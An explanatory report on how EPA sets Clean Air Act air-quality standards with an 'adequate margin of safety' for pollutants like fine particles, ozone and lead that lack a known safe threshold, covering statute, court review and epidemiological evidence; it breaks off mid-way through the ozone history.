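# Setting a margin of safety for pollutants with no known safe threshold

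## What does the Clean Air Act require, and why is the margin of safety a puzzle?

The Clean Air Act is the main federal law on air pollution in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) under the act, which limit how much of a common pollutant the outdoor air may contain. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) lists six pollutants with such limits: carbon monoxide, lead, particulate matter, ozone, nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide. Primary standards protect human health, while secondary standards protect crops, visibility, wildlife and property.

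Each standard consists of a concentration limit and a rule for averaging measurements. For example, the annual primary standard for fine particles is 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), and an area meets it if its yearly mean, averaged over three years, is no higher than that. Fine particles are airborne specks and droplets less than 2.5 micrometres across that come from engines, power plants and wood fires.

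In 1970 Congress instructed EPA to set primary standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". A margin must be measured from an anchor, a level that somebody takes to be safe or at least tolerable. Nobody has found a safe level of ozone or fine particles that could serve as the anchor, but EPA must still set standards for them.

### How EPA makes a primary standard

Under section 108 of the Act (*Air quality criteria and control techniques* in the U.S. Code), the EPA Administrator first lists pollutants that come from "numerous or diverse" sources and add to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health or welfare. Before Congress added the word "anticipated" in 1977, the Administrator had to judge that a pollutant "has an adverse effect".

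Within twelve months of listing a pollutant, the Administrator must issue "air quality criteria" for it. These criteria are a survey of the science, not limits, and must "accurately reflect the latest scientific knowledge" about the pollutant's effects at varying concentrations. EPA now publishes them as an Integrated Science Assessment. Along with the criteria, the Administrator proposes a standard, takes public comments and then issues the final rule. Section 307 of the Act requires EPA to answer each significant comment and forbids it to base the rule on data that are not in the public docket.

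Outside scientists also have a formal role through the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). Its seven members must include a physician, someone from a state air pollution agency and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. Every five years, CASAC reviews the criteria and the standards and recommends changes. The Administrator may depart from its advice but must explain any important difference. On the same five-year cycle, the Administrator must "complete a thorough review" of the science and the standards and revise them where appropriate. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) confirmed in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (June 2026) that the Administrator may also act sooner, and held that such an early revision does not need the full review.

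A new standard cleans the air only through further steps by the states and EPA. The U.S. Code requires each governor to send EPA, within a year, a list of the areas in the state that meet the standard ("attainment") and those that do not ("nonattainment"). Within three years, each state must adopt a plan to meet and maintain the standard. State officials then have to "impose controls on individual sources", as the Department of Justice's brief in *Browner v. American Trucking Associations* puts it, which might mean rules on wood fires, cars or power plants. A state that fails to produce an adequate plan faces sanctions, or a plan that EPA writes for it. These steps can be delayed. Vargas reports that in April 2026 health groups and a coalition of states sued EPA because it had not yet designated which areas meet the limit of 9 µg/m³ and which do not.

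Cost and feasibility become relevant at this later stage. Congress asked CASAC to advise on the economic effects of different strategies for attaining a standard, and the courts have read this advice as meant to help states plan, with no bearing on the level of the standard. EPA may likewise consider whether an area can attain a standard when enforcing it, but not when setting it.

### The words of section 109(b)(1)

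Section 109(b)(1) of the Clean Air Act sets the legal test for the level of a primary standard. Attaining the standard must be, in the Administrator's judgment and based on the criteria, "requisite to protect the public health", while "allowing an adequate margin of safety".

In 2001 the Supreme Court read "requisite" to mean "not lower or higher than is necessary", a reading quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002). An Administrator therefore breaks the law by setting a limit either stricter or looser than health requires.

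The sentence does not define "public health", but the Senate committee behind the 1970 law gave some guidance. Thompson's 1979 law review article, *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*, quotes the committee's report, which said the standard must protect people including "particularly sensitive citizens such as bronchial asthmatics and emphysematics" who are exposed to outdoor air in the course of an ordinary day. The committee told EPA to look at a representative sample of the sensitive group, rather than at the average healthy adult or the single frailest person in the country. It did not say how many people may run how large a risk, and of what illness, before "public health" is in danger, and Thompson doubted that judges would ever take up the question directly.

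The phrase "adequate margin of safety" came from engineering. Congress had used similar words in a 1969 mine safety law, which required hoisting cables to have "a proper margin of safety". Engineers can work out how much spare strength a cable needs because they know the load and can test how much cables vary in quality. At the 1970 Senate hearings, John Middleton, who ran the federal air pollution agency before EPA existed, proposed applying the idea to air quality. Senator Edmund Muskie, a leading sponsor of the Clean Air Act, asked him whether a standard could be set at a "no-effects" level. Middleton answered that finding one was "very likely not possible". He suggested setting the standard somewhere below the lowest level at which researchers had seen an effect, and admitted that the size of the gap "is always debatable".

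The committee took up the proposal and said the margin should guard against "hazards which research has not yet identified". That is much harder than allowing for weak rope, because nobody can measure the spread of dangers that nobody has discovered. In a 1978 case on water pollution, which Thompson quotes, the D.C. Circuit called the duty to protect against unknown dangers "a veritable paradox" and concluded that Congress must have meant to give EPA wide latitude.

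With the remaining words, "in the judgment of the Administrator", Congress gave the choice to one official, which affects how closely a court will review that choice.

### How toxicologists build a margin

For many chemicals a well-worn method exists, and it shows what a margin looks like when it does have an anchor. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) describes the steps. Researchers give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest dose at which they see no significant harm, the "no-observed-adverse-effect level". They then divide:

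safe daily dose = highest dose with no observed harm ÷ uncertainty factor

The uncertainty factor is usually a product of tens, one for each gap in the evidence. One ten allows for the chance that people are more sensitive than the test animals, and another allows for differences among people. A third applies if the study was short, and a fourth applies if even the lowest dose tested did some harm, because the calculation then has to start from a harmful dose.

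Suppose three groups of rats eat feed containing a hypothetical chemical for two years, at daily doses of 10, 50 and 250 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The two higher doses damage the liver and the lowest does not, so the calculation starts from 10. Dividing by ten for differences between rats and people gives 1, and dividing by ten again for variation among people gives 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 7 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. If the study had lasted only three months, dividing by another ten would lower the adult figure to 0.7 milligrams a day.

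The method is imprecise. EPA conceded in the same paper that the first choice of factors was "rather arbitrary", though later analysis gave it some support, and that toxicologists regard the result as a soft estimate whose uncertainty can span a factor of ten. The agency also dropped the older name, "safety factor", partly because it suggested there was no risk, which experiments seldom establish. Thompson collected similar admissions from other fields. In 1956, radiation experts limited the general public to one-tenth of the exposure they allowed workers, and a later writer on risk remarked that "the factor one-eleventh is never chosen". EPA still used the method in its *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023), on a group of industrial chemicals. It started from the same kinds of anchor, or from a dose estimated by fitting a curve to the data, and divided by uncertainty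 factors.

The method depends on the belief that the body can repair or compensate for small injuries, so a poison causes illness only above some dose, the threshold, at which it overwhelms those defences. The division is meant to bring the permitted dose safely below the threshold of even a sensitive person.

Without a threshold, the only harmless dose is zero, and dividing zero by a hundred still gives zero. A regulator could instead start from the lowest level at which studies have found harm, as Middleton suggested, and divide that by ten. But if harm is proportional to exposure, a tenth of the exposure still causes a tenth of the harm. That is a real improvement, but it does not make the exposure safe, and the same would be true of dividing by five or fifty.

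### Three propositions that do not fit together

The difficulty for ozone and fine particles comes from three statements, each with good authority behind it.

1. A primary standard must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety.
2. Nobody knows of a level above zero at which ozone or fine particles do no harm.
3. EPA may not weigh the cost of a standard when it sets one.

The Clean Air Act itself requires standards that protect public health with a margin of safety. The view that these pollutants have no known safe level is a scientific judgment. EPA concluded in 1997 that ozone was a non-threshold pollutant and that particles might be, and the Supreme Court described both as non-threshold in 2001. The ban on considering cost when setting the standards comes from a reading of the Act that the D.C. Circuit adopted in 1980 and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001.

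An Administrator choosing among annual limits of 12, 10 and 8 µg/m³ for fine particles can expect each lower limit to result in less harm. If "protect" means that no one falls ill, the same reasoning leads past 8 to zero. If it means that some illness is tolerable, the Administrator needs a reason for tolerating a particular amount and no more. In most regulation that reason would be cost, because at some point removing another microgram costs more than it is worth. Congress ruled out cost as a reason here, so the choice seems to be between zero and an arbitrary limit.

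The problem would be easier if any one of these statements were false. If the pollutant had a known threshold, EPA could set the standard below it, as toxicologists do. If EPA could consider cost, it could stop tightening the standard where the expense exceeded the benefit. If the Act did not require a margin of safety, EPA could tighten the standard only as far as harm had been proven.

### Why Congress did not mean zero

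There is little sign that Congress wanted standards set at zero, though zero would at least be a principled answer. Muskie made the clearest statement on this in the Senate debate of 8 June 1977 (Congressional Record, 1977). "There is no threshold health effect", he told a colleague, adding that witnesses had been saying so for fourteen years. He said the national standards were therefore "not an absolute protection for health". Anyone who wanted absolute protection "would have to get down to zero emissions", which he called impossible in the areas with dirty air.

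Muskie's remark is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1970. He was one senator speaking seven years later, and he was arguing about a different provision, on keeping clean areas clean. But a 1977 House committee report, which Thompson quotes, took a similar view, calling the safe threshold "at best, a necessary myth" and concluding that the margin of safety was "also an illusion". Congress then amended section 109 to add the five-year review and the scientific committee. It left the sentence about an adequate margin unchanged, although members who had read the report knew that science could not supply what the sentence described.

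The Act's wording also suggests that Congress did not expect the standards to be zero. A standard "requisite" to protect health can be no stricter than necessary, a restriction that would make little sense if the limit were always going to be zero. Congress also asked CASAC to advise on how much pollution comes from natural sources, which emission controls cannot remove. Legislators openly contemplated zero for a separate class of "hazardous" pollutants. The 1970 law required an "ample" margin for these, and Muskie warned the Senate that this could close plants and could lead to standards that "allowed for no measurable emissions". He gave no such warning about the ordinary standards. EPA took the same view in its 1997 ozone rule, describing its task as reducing risks "sufficiently to protect public health" and accepting that a zero-risk standard was not possible.

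### Who reviews the number, and how

Section 307 gives the D.C. Circuit sole jurisdiction over challenges to the national standards the Administrator sets, and challengers have sixty days to file after EPA publishes notice of the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Who Can Hear Challenges to Clean Air Act Actions* (2025) traces the section's present form to 1977, when a House committee adopted the views of G. William Frick, then EPA's general counsel. Frick favoured a single court wherever national uniformity was desirable, and thought the D.C. Circuit suitable because it had expertise in administrative law and knew the Act well. Regional appeals courts usually hear disputes about EPA's decisions on a single state's plan. In two cases in June 2025, the Supreme Court redrew the boundary between their jurisdiction and the D.C. Circuit's, but challenges to national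 standards stayed with the D.C. Circuit. Because it hears all of these challenges, the D.C. Circuit has built up nearly all the case law on what an adequate margin is, with occasional correction from the Supreme Court.

The judges decide independently whether EPA had legal authority to act, but they use a much gentler test, arbitrary-and-capricious review, to decide whether the number itself is sound. In the 2026 case, the D.C. Circuit listed four ways an agency can fail that test: relying on a factor that Congress did not allow, entirely overlooking an important aspect of the problem, giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or making a choice too implausible to be put down to expertise or a difference of view. The judges give EPA "an extreme degree of deference" when it evaluates scientific data within its expertise.

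Judges still examine the evidence when they defer to EPA. In 2002, the D.C. Circuit described its inquiry into the facts as "searching and careful" but limited. The judges do not settle disagreements among experts, and they will uphold a reasonable choice even where the record would also support a different one. If EPA fails the test, the court can remand the rule, which sends it back for more work or better reasons, or vacate it, which cancels it.

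For a pollutant without a threshold, this means that challengers cannot win just by naming another number the evidence would support. Industry groups made a similar argument in the 2026 case, saying that EPA's own reasoning supported 10 µg/m³ more than 9. The judges accepted that 9 was not "the only permissible judgment on this record" but upheld it.

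## What does it mean that ozone and fine particles have no known safe level?

Someone who calls ozone or fine particles "non-threshold" pollutants may mean that any amount above zero does harm. A more cautious speaker may mean only that researchers have looked for a harmless level and not found one. It could also be that everyone can tolerate some pollution, but people differ so much that no single level is harmless for all of them.

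Officials and judges have switched between these meanings. EPA was describing the limits of current knowledge when it wrote in its 1997 ozone rule that it did not seem possible to name a level at which one could conclude "with confidence" that no adverse effects were likely. When the D.C. Circuit quoted that passage in 2002, it made a claim about the pollutant itself, defining a non-threshold pollutant as one that "causes adverse health effects at any non-zero atmospheric concentration". EPA (2012) made the same switch within two sentences of a letter about fine particles, writing that studies had "not observed a level at which premature mortality effects do not occur" and then that "there is no threshold level". It credited the stronger statement to independent expert panels. EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) had already compiled comments from scientific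 advisers and a statement by the American Heart Association.

### How personal thresholds disappear in a crowd

Suppose each of a million people can breathe fine particles without harm up to some personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 20 µg/m³. Air at 1 µg/m³ exceeds the limits of 50,000 people, and air at 2 µg/m³ exceeds the limits of 100,000. The number of people harmed rises in a straight line from zero, even though every person has a threshold. A researcher who counts deaths across the whole population can't see those individual thresholds, only the straight line.

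Some spread of this kind is very likely. EPA's *Preamble to the Integrated Science Assessments* (2026), which sets out how the agency reviews the science, lists age, genetic background, nutrition and the state of the immune system among the factors that affect a person's response. A person's limit presumably also changes over time, since someone with pneumonia can tolerate less than they could before falling ill.

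The legal consequences depend on which meaning is true. If people have different thresholds, EPA can protect most of them completely, and the question is how many of the frailest the standard must cover. The Senate committee of 1970 partly answered that question with its representative sample of the sensitive group. If nobody has a threshold, every standard above zero leaves everyone with some risk. And if researchers have merely failed to find a threshold, a better study might still find one, giving the margin of safety the starting point it lacks.

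### Why the low end is hard to see

The best evidence on fine particles comes from cohort studies, in which researchers follow a large group of people for years and compare death rates at different levels of pollution. Plotting harm against pollution gives a concentration-response curve. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels* (Boogaard, Crouse and colleagues, 2024) reviews three very large studies, in the United States, Canada and Europe, that were designed to measure this curve at low pollution levels. The Health Effects Institute, a research body in Boston, paid for the studies and employs several of the reviewers, though an independent panel examined the work.

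Nobody in these studies breathed air free of particles. The lowest annual exposures were about 2.5 µg/m³ in Canada, 2.8 in the United States and 3.2 in the main European group. Any estimate of risk below those levels is an extrapolation, and few people had exposures just above them.

Researchers also have to estimate what each person breathed. Most monitors are in cities, so researchers use models based on satellite images, weather and land use to estimate pollution in the countryside, where the air is cleanest. The American study assigned exposure by zip code. Boogaard and colleagues point out that the average zip code covers 24 square kilometres in Los Angeles County but 268 in Texas.

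Errors of this kind can hide a threshold. If harm began at 6 µg/m³ and the estimates were often wrong by a microgram or two, some people recorded at 5 would actually breathe 7, slightly raising the death rate for that group. Some people recorded at 7 would actually breathe 5, slightly lowering the rate for theirs. The sharp bend at 6 would then look like a gentle slope. EPA acknowledges that sparse data, exposure error and differences between people all tend to "linearize" the curve and can obscure a threshold if there is one. Researchers would therefore expect to see a fairly straight line whether the true relationship was straight or had a bend that their methods blurred.

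Another problem is confounding, where something else that affects health varies along with pollution. In most of the large studies, each extra microgram raises the death rate by less than 1%, so a modest difference in smoking or income could have a larger effect. Americans who breathe the cleanest air tend to live in small towns and rural areas, with lower incomes, less access to health care and more diabetes. Their poor health could mask the benefit of clean air. In a city, pollution could look more harmful than it is if the people living beside a motorway are poor and less healthy for other reasons.

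Some of the damage that a study attributes to current fine-particle levels may come from higher exposure in the past. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, filed for 25 states challenging the 2024 standard, notes that the national average fell from 13.5 to 7.6 µg/m³ in the first two decades of this century. A person who breathes 8 µg/m³ today may have breathed nearly twice as much for years.

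### From six cities to 61 million people

The modern evidence starts with Harvard's Six Cities study, *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993), which followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Critics had faulted earlier comparisons between cities for ignoring smoking, but the Harvard researchers asked each participant about it. After they adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted (95% confidence interval, 8% to 47%). They acknowledged that they could not exclude the effects of other, unmeasured risks "with certainty".

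Lepeule, Laden and colleagues (2012), in *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*, extended the follow-up to 2009, by which time more than half the participants had died. Each additional 10 µg/m³ was associated with a 14% higher death rate, and the relationship looked linear down to 8 µg/m³. The evidence for linearity is thin, however. Everyone in a city had the same exposure figure, so each year had only six levels to compare. For 2001 to 2009, the cleanest period, the estimate was a 19% higher death rate, with a confidence interval from 9% lower to 55% higher.

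Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, gave researchers a large enough population to study. Di, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population*, used the records of nearly 61 million people aged 65 or over, of whom 22.6 million died between 2000 and 2012. They estimated fine-particle and ozone levels on a one-kilometre grid and matched them to 39,716 zip codes. An extra 10 µg/m³ of fine particles was associated with 7.3% more deaths, or roughly 0.7% per µg/m³.

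They then kept only the years in which a person's exposure was below 12 µg/m³ of particles and 50 parts per billion (ppb) of ozone. The association grew to 13.6% per 10 µg/m³. A threshold a little below 12 should have weakened it, because many of the remaining people would have been breathing harmless air. A flexible curve fitted to the data showed no threshold down to about 5 µg/m³. The result is strong evidence against a threshold at, say, 10 µg/m³ for older Americans as a group, but it provides little evidence about one at 3 or 4 µg/m³.

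### Canada and Europe disagree about the shape

Boogaard and colleagues reviewed three studies, including a later Medicare analysis with data up to 2016. The European team pooled 15 smaller cohorts with good information on lifestyle in one analysis, and used seven large administrative cohorts built from census and death records in a second.

| Study | People | Mean exposure (µg/m³) | Extra deaths per 5 µg/m³ | Same, exposures below 12 only | Shape of the curve at low levels |
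|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Medicare | 68.5 million | 10 | 3–4% | 11–17% | Nearly straight |
| Canada | 7.1 million | 8 | 4% | 3% | Steeper than at high levels |
| Europe, pooled | 325,000 | 15 | 13% | 30% | Steeper than at high levels |
| Europe, administrative | 28 million | 8–19, by country | 5% | 10% | Steeper overall, but varies by country |

All the teams found more deaths with more pollution below 12 µg/m³, and none reported a threshold. If the curve is steeper at low concentrations, each added microgram per cubic meter does more harm there than at higher concentrations. The Canadian researchers later used their results to revise a worldwide curve, which raised the estimated number of deaths from fine particles by 1.5 million a year.

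The detailed results are less consistent. When the Canadian team looked only at people exposed to less than 10 µg/m³, about 70% of the cohort, the association disappeared. If the curve were steepest at low levels, the association should have been stronger in this group, and Boogaard and colleagues call this an inconsistency "that is not readily explained". In two Canadian regions, the Prairies and the west-central area, higher pollution was associated with fewer deaths. In Europe, the data below 10 µg/m³ came mainly from Norway and Stockholm. In the Medicare study, the estimate roughly quadrupled when the researchers included only people exposed to less than 12 µg/m³. That might reflect a steeper curve, but the restriction also removed most residents of major cities, and the remaining group may be frailer.

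To test whether different methods explained the disagreement, the three teams reanalysed their data on people aged 65 and over, using the same exposure model and, as far as possible, the same adjustments. This reduced the disagreement only slightly. COMEAP, Britain's official advisory committee on air pollution and health, examined the results in *Shape of the concentration-response curve linking PM2.5 with all-cause mortality* (2025). In the American data, risk dipped a little at the lowest concentrations and then rose sharply between 7 and 9 µg/m³, whereas in Canada and Norway it rose fastest at the lowest concentrations. The average of the three curves rose continuously from about 4 µg/m³, but with wide uncertainty below 7 µg/m³.

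COMEAP doubted that this average described any real population. It kept the straight line it had used before, partly because the combined results were compatible with one and because it wanted one standard approach for different pollutants. The straight line is thus partly a convention, which the committee kept because nobody could agree on a replacement. The committee still recommended cutting pollution where the air already meets the standards, because there "remains a lack of evidence" of a threshold.

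Other recent work also leaves open whether a safe threshold exists. Hess and Chan (2025), in *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort*, compared 2.8 million people who had died with 27.7 million who had not. In the tenth of the population with the cleanest air, they found that the risk of death rose with pollution only among Native Americans. This is roughly what one would expect if sensitive groups have lower thresholds than other people. It could also be due to some hardship missing from the study's records, or to the difficulty of estimating exposure in remote places.

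A 2026 study from Yunnan, China, *Exposure-response relationship between ambient PM2.5 and SO2 with COPD and SAD prevalence*, reports a threshold of about 21 µg/m³ for chronic lung disease among people already at high risk of it. But it describes the range around that figure as a window of "accelerated risk", which is compatible with some harm below it. The study also measured lung disease rather than deaths, and its threshold is more than twice the current American limit. For heart disease, *Invisible exposure, visible harm*, a November 2026 review, concludes that researchers have still not identified a harmless concentration.

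The cohort evidence on ozone is much weaker. Di and colleagues found 1.1% more deaths for each additional 10 ppb in the warm season, but only 0.1% more when they used readings from the nearest monitor instead of their model. They saw no threshold down to 30 ppb, yet in the later Medicare analysis the curve was almost flat below 45 ppb. In Europe, higher ozone was associated with fewer deaths, probably in part because ozone there tends to be low where other pollutants are high. The case that ozone has no known safe level relies more on studies of shorter exposures, including laboratory tests on volunteers.

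### Do the particles cause the deaths?

These curves can guide a standard only if fine particles actually cause the deaths. EPA grades the evidence for each health effect on a five-step scale. To assign the top grade, "causal", reviewers must be able to rule out chance, confounding and other biases "with reasonable confidence". They combine cohort studies with animal experiments and tests in which volunteers breathe polluted air, because a plausible biological mechanism makes coincidence less likely.

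In its 2019 science assessment, EPA gave its highest rating to the evidence linking fine particles to cardiovascular disease and death. EPA's *Supplement to the 2019 Integrated Science Assessment for Particulate Matter* (2022) reviewed newer research on those effects, prominently including the Medicare and Canadian studies. CASAC called the draft "a well-written, comprehensive evaluation" and considered it adequate for rulemaking once EPA had addressed the committee's comments.

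Lepeule and colleagues listed several objections from sceptics: the usual models might not adjust properly for other risks, the curve might not be straight, and the studies contained few observations at or below the official standards of the time. To address the first objection, the team let the effects of smoking, sex and education vary from year to year, and their results barely changed. The Kentucky Attorney General argues more generally that scientific uncertainty grows as the limits fall.

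Smoking, the most obvious alternative explanation for the deaths, is unlikely to account for the whole association. Medicare's records do not include smoking, so Di and colleagues used a survey of 57,154 Medicare members that did. They found that smoking and income had no significant association with pollution, so neither was likely to explain the deaths. In a Canadian survey of 540,900 people, adjusting for lifestyle reduced the estimate from 6% to about 4% per 5 µg/m³. In Europe, the cohorts with lifestyle data produced larger estimates than those without.

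The later Medicare team also used methods that imitate a randomised trial. They matched or weighted people so that groups with different exposures were alike in every recorded characteristic, and then compared death rates. Across the full population the results were close to those of the conventional models, 3% to 4% per 5 µg/m³. The finding therefore does not depend on one statistical technique, but it could still be biased by unrecorded characteristics, which these methods cannot balance.

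Some cohorts show no association between particles and mortality. *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease*, for example, found none with deaths from all causes among male health professionals in the American Northeast and Midwest. A single null result carries limited weight against the reviews that Boogaard and colleagues cite, which pooled 25 and 33 studies and both found about 4% more deaths per 5 µg/m³. Many studies can share a bias, but it would have to operate in similar ways in countries with different cities, incomes and health systems.

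A harder objection is that another pollutant may be responsible. In the large European administrative cohorts, the association with fine particles disappeared when the researchers adjusted for nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes largely from traffic. In the pooled cohort, the association remained after the same adjustment. Fine particles are also a mixture that varies from place to place, which may be one reason the curves differ.

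There is strong evidence that fine particles shorten lives, even at levels somewhat below 12 µg/m³. Below about 7 µg/m³, the studies still mostly point to harm, but they conflict about how much. They cannot establish that the harm continues all the way to zero.

### A straight line has no stopping point

Even if all this uncertainty disappeared and the curve turned out to be perfectly straight, EPA would not know where to set the limit. Take an invented region of a million people where, in air free of particles, 8,000 would die each year. Suppose each microgram of fine particles per cubic metre adds 0.7% of that baseline, close to the Medicare estimate:

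extra deaths per microgram = 0.007 × 8,000 = 56 a year

Lowering the concentration from 12 to 9 µg/m³ removes three micrograms and saves 168 lives a year. Lowering it from 9 to 6 saves another 168, as does going from 6 to 3. An official who thinks 168 lives justify the first step has no health reason to refuse the second, because it does exactly as much good. (The statistical models usually multiply risks instead of adding them, but at these levels that makes little difference. Twelve micrograms would add 8.7% to the death rate instead of 8.4%.)

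A curve of a different shape would change the answer. If each microgram below 9 did twice the harm, as a curve steeper at the bottom might imply, going from 9 to 6 would save 336 lives, and the case for a second step would be stronger than for the first. If harm stopped at 7, the same step would save 112 lives, all from the reduction between 9 and 7, and EPA would have a safe level on which to base the standard. The American data allow for a threshold like this, but the Canadian and Norwegian data suggest the opposite.

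Doubt about harm at low levels doesn't by itself determine where to stop. Suppose the official is sure the line holds down to 9 but sees only a 50% chance that it continues below that, and no harm below 9 if it doesn't. Going to 6 would still save an expected 84 lives, down from 168. To stop at 9, the official has to decide how much confidence a further reduction requires. EPA has approached that decision by looking at the average pollution levels in its key studies.

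## How did the court first accept standards set without a proven safe level?

Before EPA worked from study averages, it estimated the levels at which pollution began to make people ill and set limits somewhat lower. It often could not say that these limits were harmless. Between 1980 and 1990, the D.C. Circuit upheld such limits for lead, ozone and particles.

### Lead: from a child's blood to the air

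Lead was the easiest of these pollutants to regulate, because doctors could measure it in blood and knew roughly which amounts went with which illnesses. EPA at first relied on petrol rules, since car exhaust produced 88% of the country's lead emissions. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued in 1975 and won an order that led to an air standard. In October 1978 EPA set the limit at 1.5 µg/m³, averaged over three months. The Lead Industries Association, a trade group, and St. Joe Minerals, a lead producer, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike it down. Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright upheld it in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980).

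EPA's scientific review linked effects in children to the amount of lead in their blood, in micrograms per decilitre (µg/dl):

| Blood lead (µg/dl) | Effect in children |
|---|---|
| 15–20 | First chemical sign that lead is disturbing the production of haem, which the blood needs to carry oxygen |
| 40 | Anaemia |
| 50–60 | Subtle damage to thinking and behaviour |
| 80–100 | Severe brain damage |

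From these figures EPA chose 30 µg/dl as the "maximum safe" level for a child. It considered the chemical change potentially harmful from 15 µg/dl, but counted it as an adverse effect only from 30. Government doctors already used 30 as the cut-off when screening children for lead poisoning, and it was below the level of 40 associated with anaemia. EPA's choice therefore depended partly on a judgment about which changes in the body matter.

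Children who breathe the same air have different amounts of lead in their blood, so EPA next decided that 99.5% of children aged one to five should be below 30. Blood lead follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. With the spread that EPA assumed (a geometric standard deviation of 1.3), the child at the 99.5% mark has about 1.97 times as much lead as the typical child. EPA estimated that food, paint, dust and other sources besides air supplied 12 µg/dl, and that each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added 2 µg/dl to a child's blood. The rest was arithmetic:

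typical child's blood lead = 30 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 15 µg/dl

share left for air = 15 − 12 = 3 µg/dl

limit for air = 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 µg/m³

The United States had about 20 million children under five. If all of them had breathed air at the limit, roughly 100,000 would still have had more than 30 µg/dl of lead in their blood.

The result is very sensitive to the starting point, because most of a child's lead came from sources other than air. The Lead Industries Association asked why the safe level should be 30 rather than 35. Starting from 35, the same arithmetic gives a limit of 2.9 µg/m³, nearly twice as high. Wright did not really answer the question. He found enough evidence that harm began at 30 to uphold that figure, whether or not 35 would also have left an adequate margin below anaemia.

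The challengers also objected to where EPA had put the margin. EPA said it had allowed for safety in two places, the choices of 30 and 99.5%. The companies counted more, including the estimate of 12 µg/dl from other sources and the ratio of 2, and pointed out that the Act requires a "margin" and not "margins". St. Joe wanted EPA to find the highest concentration in air that protects health and then lower it by a margin, much as toxicologists do. EPA had considered adding the margin at the end but thought lead's many sources made this too complicated.

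Wright held that the Act did not require St. Joe's method and that choosing between methods was "a policy choice" for the Administrator. He distinguished facts that a court can check against the record from questions at the "frontiers of scientific knowledge", where the evidence does not settle the answer and an official has to decide how cautious to be. On those questions the Administrator must admit to making a policy judgment and give reasons for it, and the judges ask only whether the reasons are rational. Wright was discussing the method, not the size of the margin, but EPA had built its caution into the choices of 30 and 99.5%, so leaving those choices to EPA largely let it set the size of the margin too.

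The history of the rule shows how much freedom this gave the agency. EPA's 1977 proposal had also set the limit at 1.5 µg/m³, but it did so by taking 15 µg/dl, the lowest level at which anyone had reported the chemical change, as the target for the average child. After critics attacked that choice, EPA raised its estimate of the harmful level to 30, and the new 99.5% calculation then brought the target back down to 15. The association accused EPA of deciding on the answer in advance. Wright replied that the industry's own experts had recommended the statistical method and had objected to it only after seeing the result. That is a fair answer to the charge, but EPA had still doubled its estimate of the harmful level without changing the limit.

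### Why EPA could not consider cost

St. Joe argued that the margin could be "adequate" only if EPA considered what industry could afford and what technology could achieve. Wright called the argument "totally without merit", and the rule against considering cost originated in his reasons. Section 111 of the Act, which covers new factories and power plants, expressly requires EPA to consider cost, while section 109 mentions only health and welfare. The Senate committee had written in 1970 that existing polluters "either should meet the standard of the law or be closed down". The committee had also said the margin was meant to guard against undiscovered hazards, a purpose unrelated to cost.

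The contrast with section 111 is weak evidence on its own, since Congress may stay silent for many reasons, but the committee's willingness to see plants close makes the argument much stronger. Wright also cited a letter from Dow Chemical, which had asked Congress in 1977 to add "social and economic factors" to section 109. Dow would have had no reason to ask if EPA could already consider them.

The Lead Industries Association also argued that Congress had feared economic damage and so had allowed EPA to prevent only effects that were "clearly harmful", which would exclude a chemical change that no doctor could see in an examination. Wright found no such limit in the Act. He reasoned that the margin of safety also covers effects whose importance doctors dispute, so EPA could not be expected to wait until they agreed.

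Anyone who thought the result too expensive had to ask Congress to change the law. When EPA announced the lead standard, it promised to study the economic effects for 18 months and said it might itself seek changes to the Act if those effects proved "unwarranted by the health protection involved".

### Ozone: a margin because the threshold is unknown

For lead, EPA could name a blood level at which harm began, and it had once thought it could do something similar for smog. In 1971 it limited photochemical oxidants, the irritant gases in smog, to 0.08 parts per million (ppm) in any hour. It explained then that this limit was "substantially below the most likely threshold level" suggested by a study of asthma patients (quoted in EPA, 1978). When the agency reexamined the study, it concluded that the patients had more attacks only when oxidants reached about 0.25 ppm.

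EPA's *Revisions to the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Photochemical Oxidants* (1979) replaced the old standard with a limit of 0.12 parts per million for ozone. EPA now wrote that nobody could identify a threshold with certainty. Researchers had mostly tested small groups of fairly healthy people in otherwise clean air, and had seldom exposed people with serious lung disease to ozone, for ethical reasons. The evidence formed a continuum, from levels at which harm was certain down to levels at which the signs of harm were faint and disputed.

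EPA wrote that the Act required a margin of safety precisely because the threshold was "actually unknown". On this view, the margin protects people if officials have overestimated the level at which harm begins.

To estimate the concentration at which harm probably began, EPA interviewed health experts about a person more sensitive than 99% of the asthmatics and others in the sensitive group. For four kinds of effect, the experts' median estimates ran from 0.15 to 0.18 ppm, though individual answers ranged from 0.07 to 0.38 ppm. EPA combined these estimates with a panel's advice and the published studies, and settled on a probable range of 0.15 to 0.25 ppm.

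EPA then gave reasons for setting the standard lower. One experiment with sulphur dioxide had suggested that ozone might do more damage in combination with other pollutants. Laboratory animals that breathed 0.10 ppm caught bacterial infections more easily. Two inconclusive studies of people had reported effects at around 0.10 ppm, and hardly anyone had studied exposure over many years. EPA declined to adopt a fixed margin for all pollutants because their effects and the evidence differ too much.

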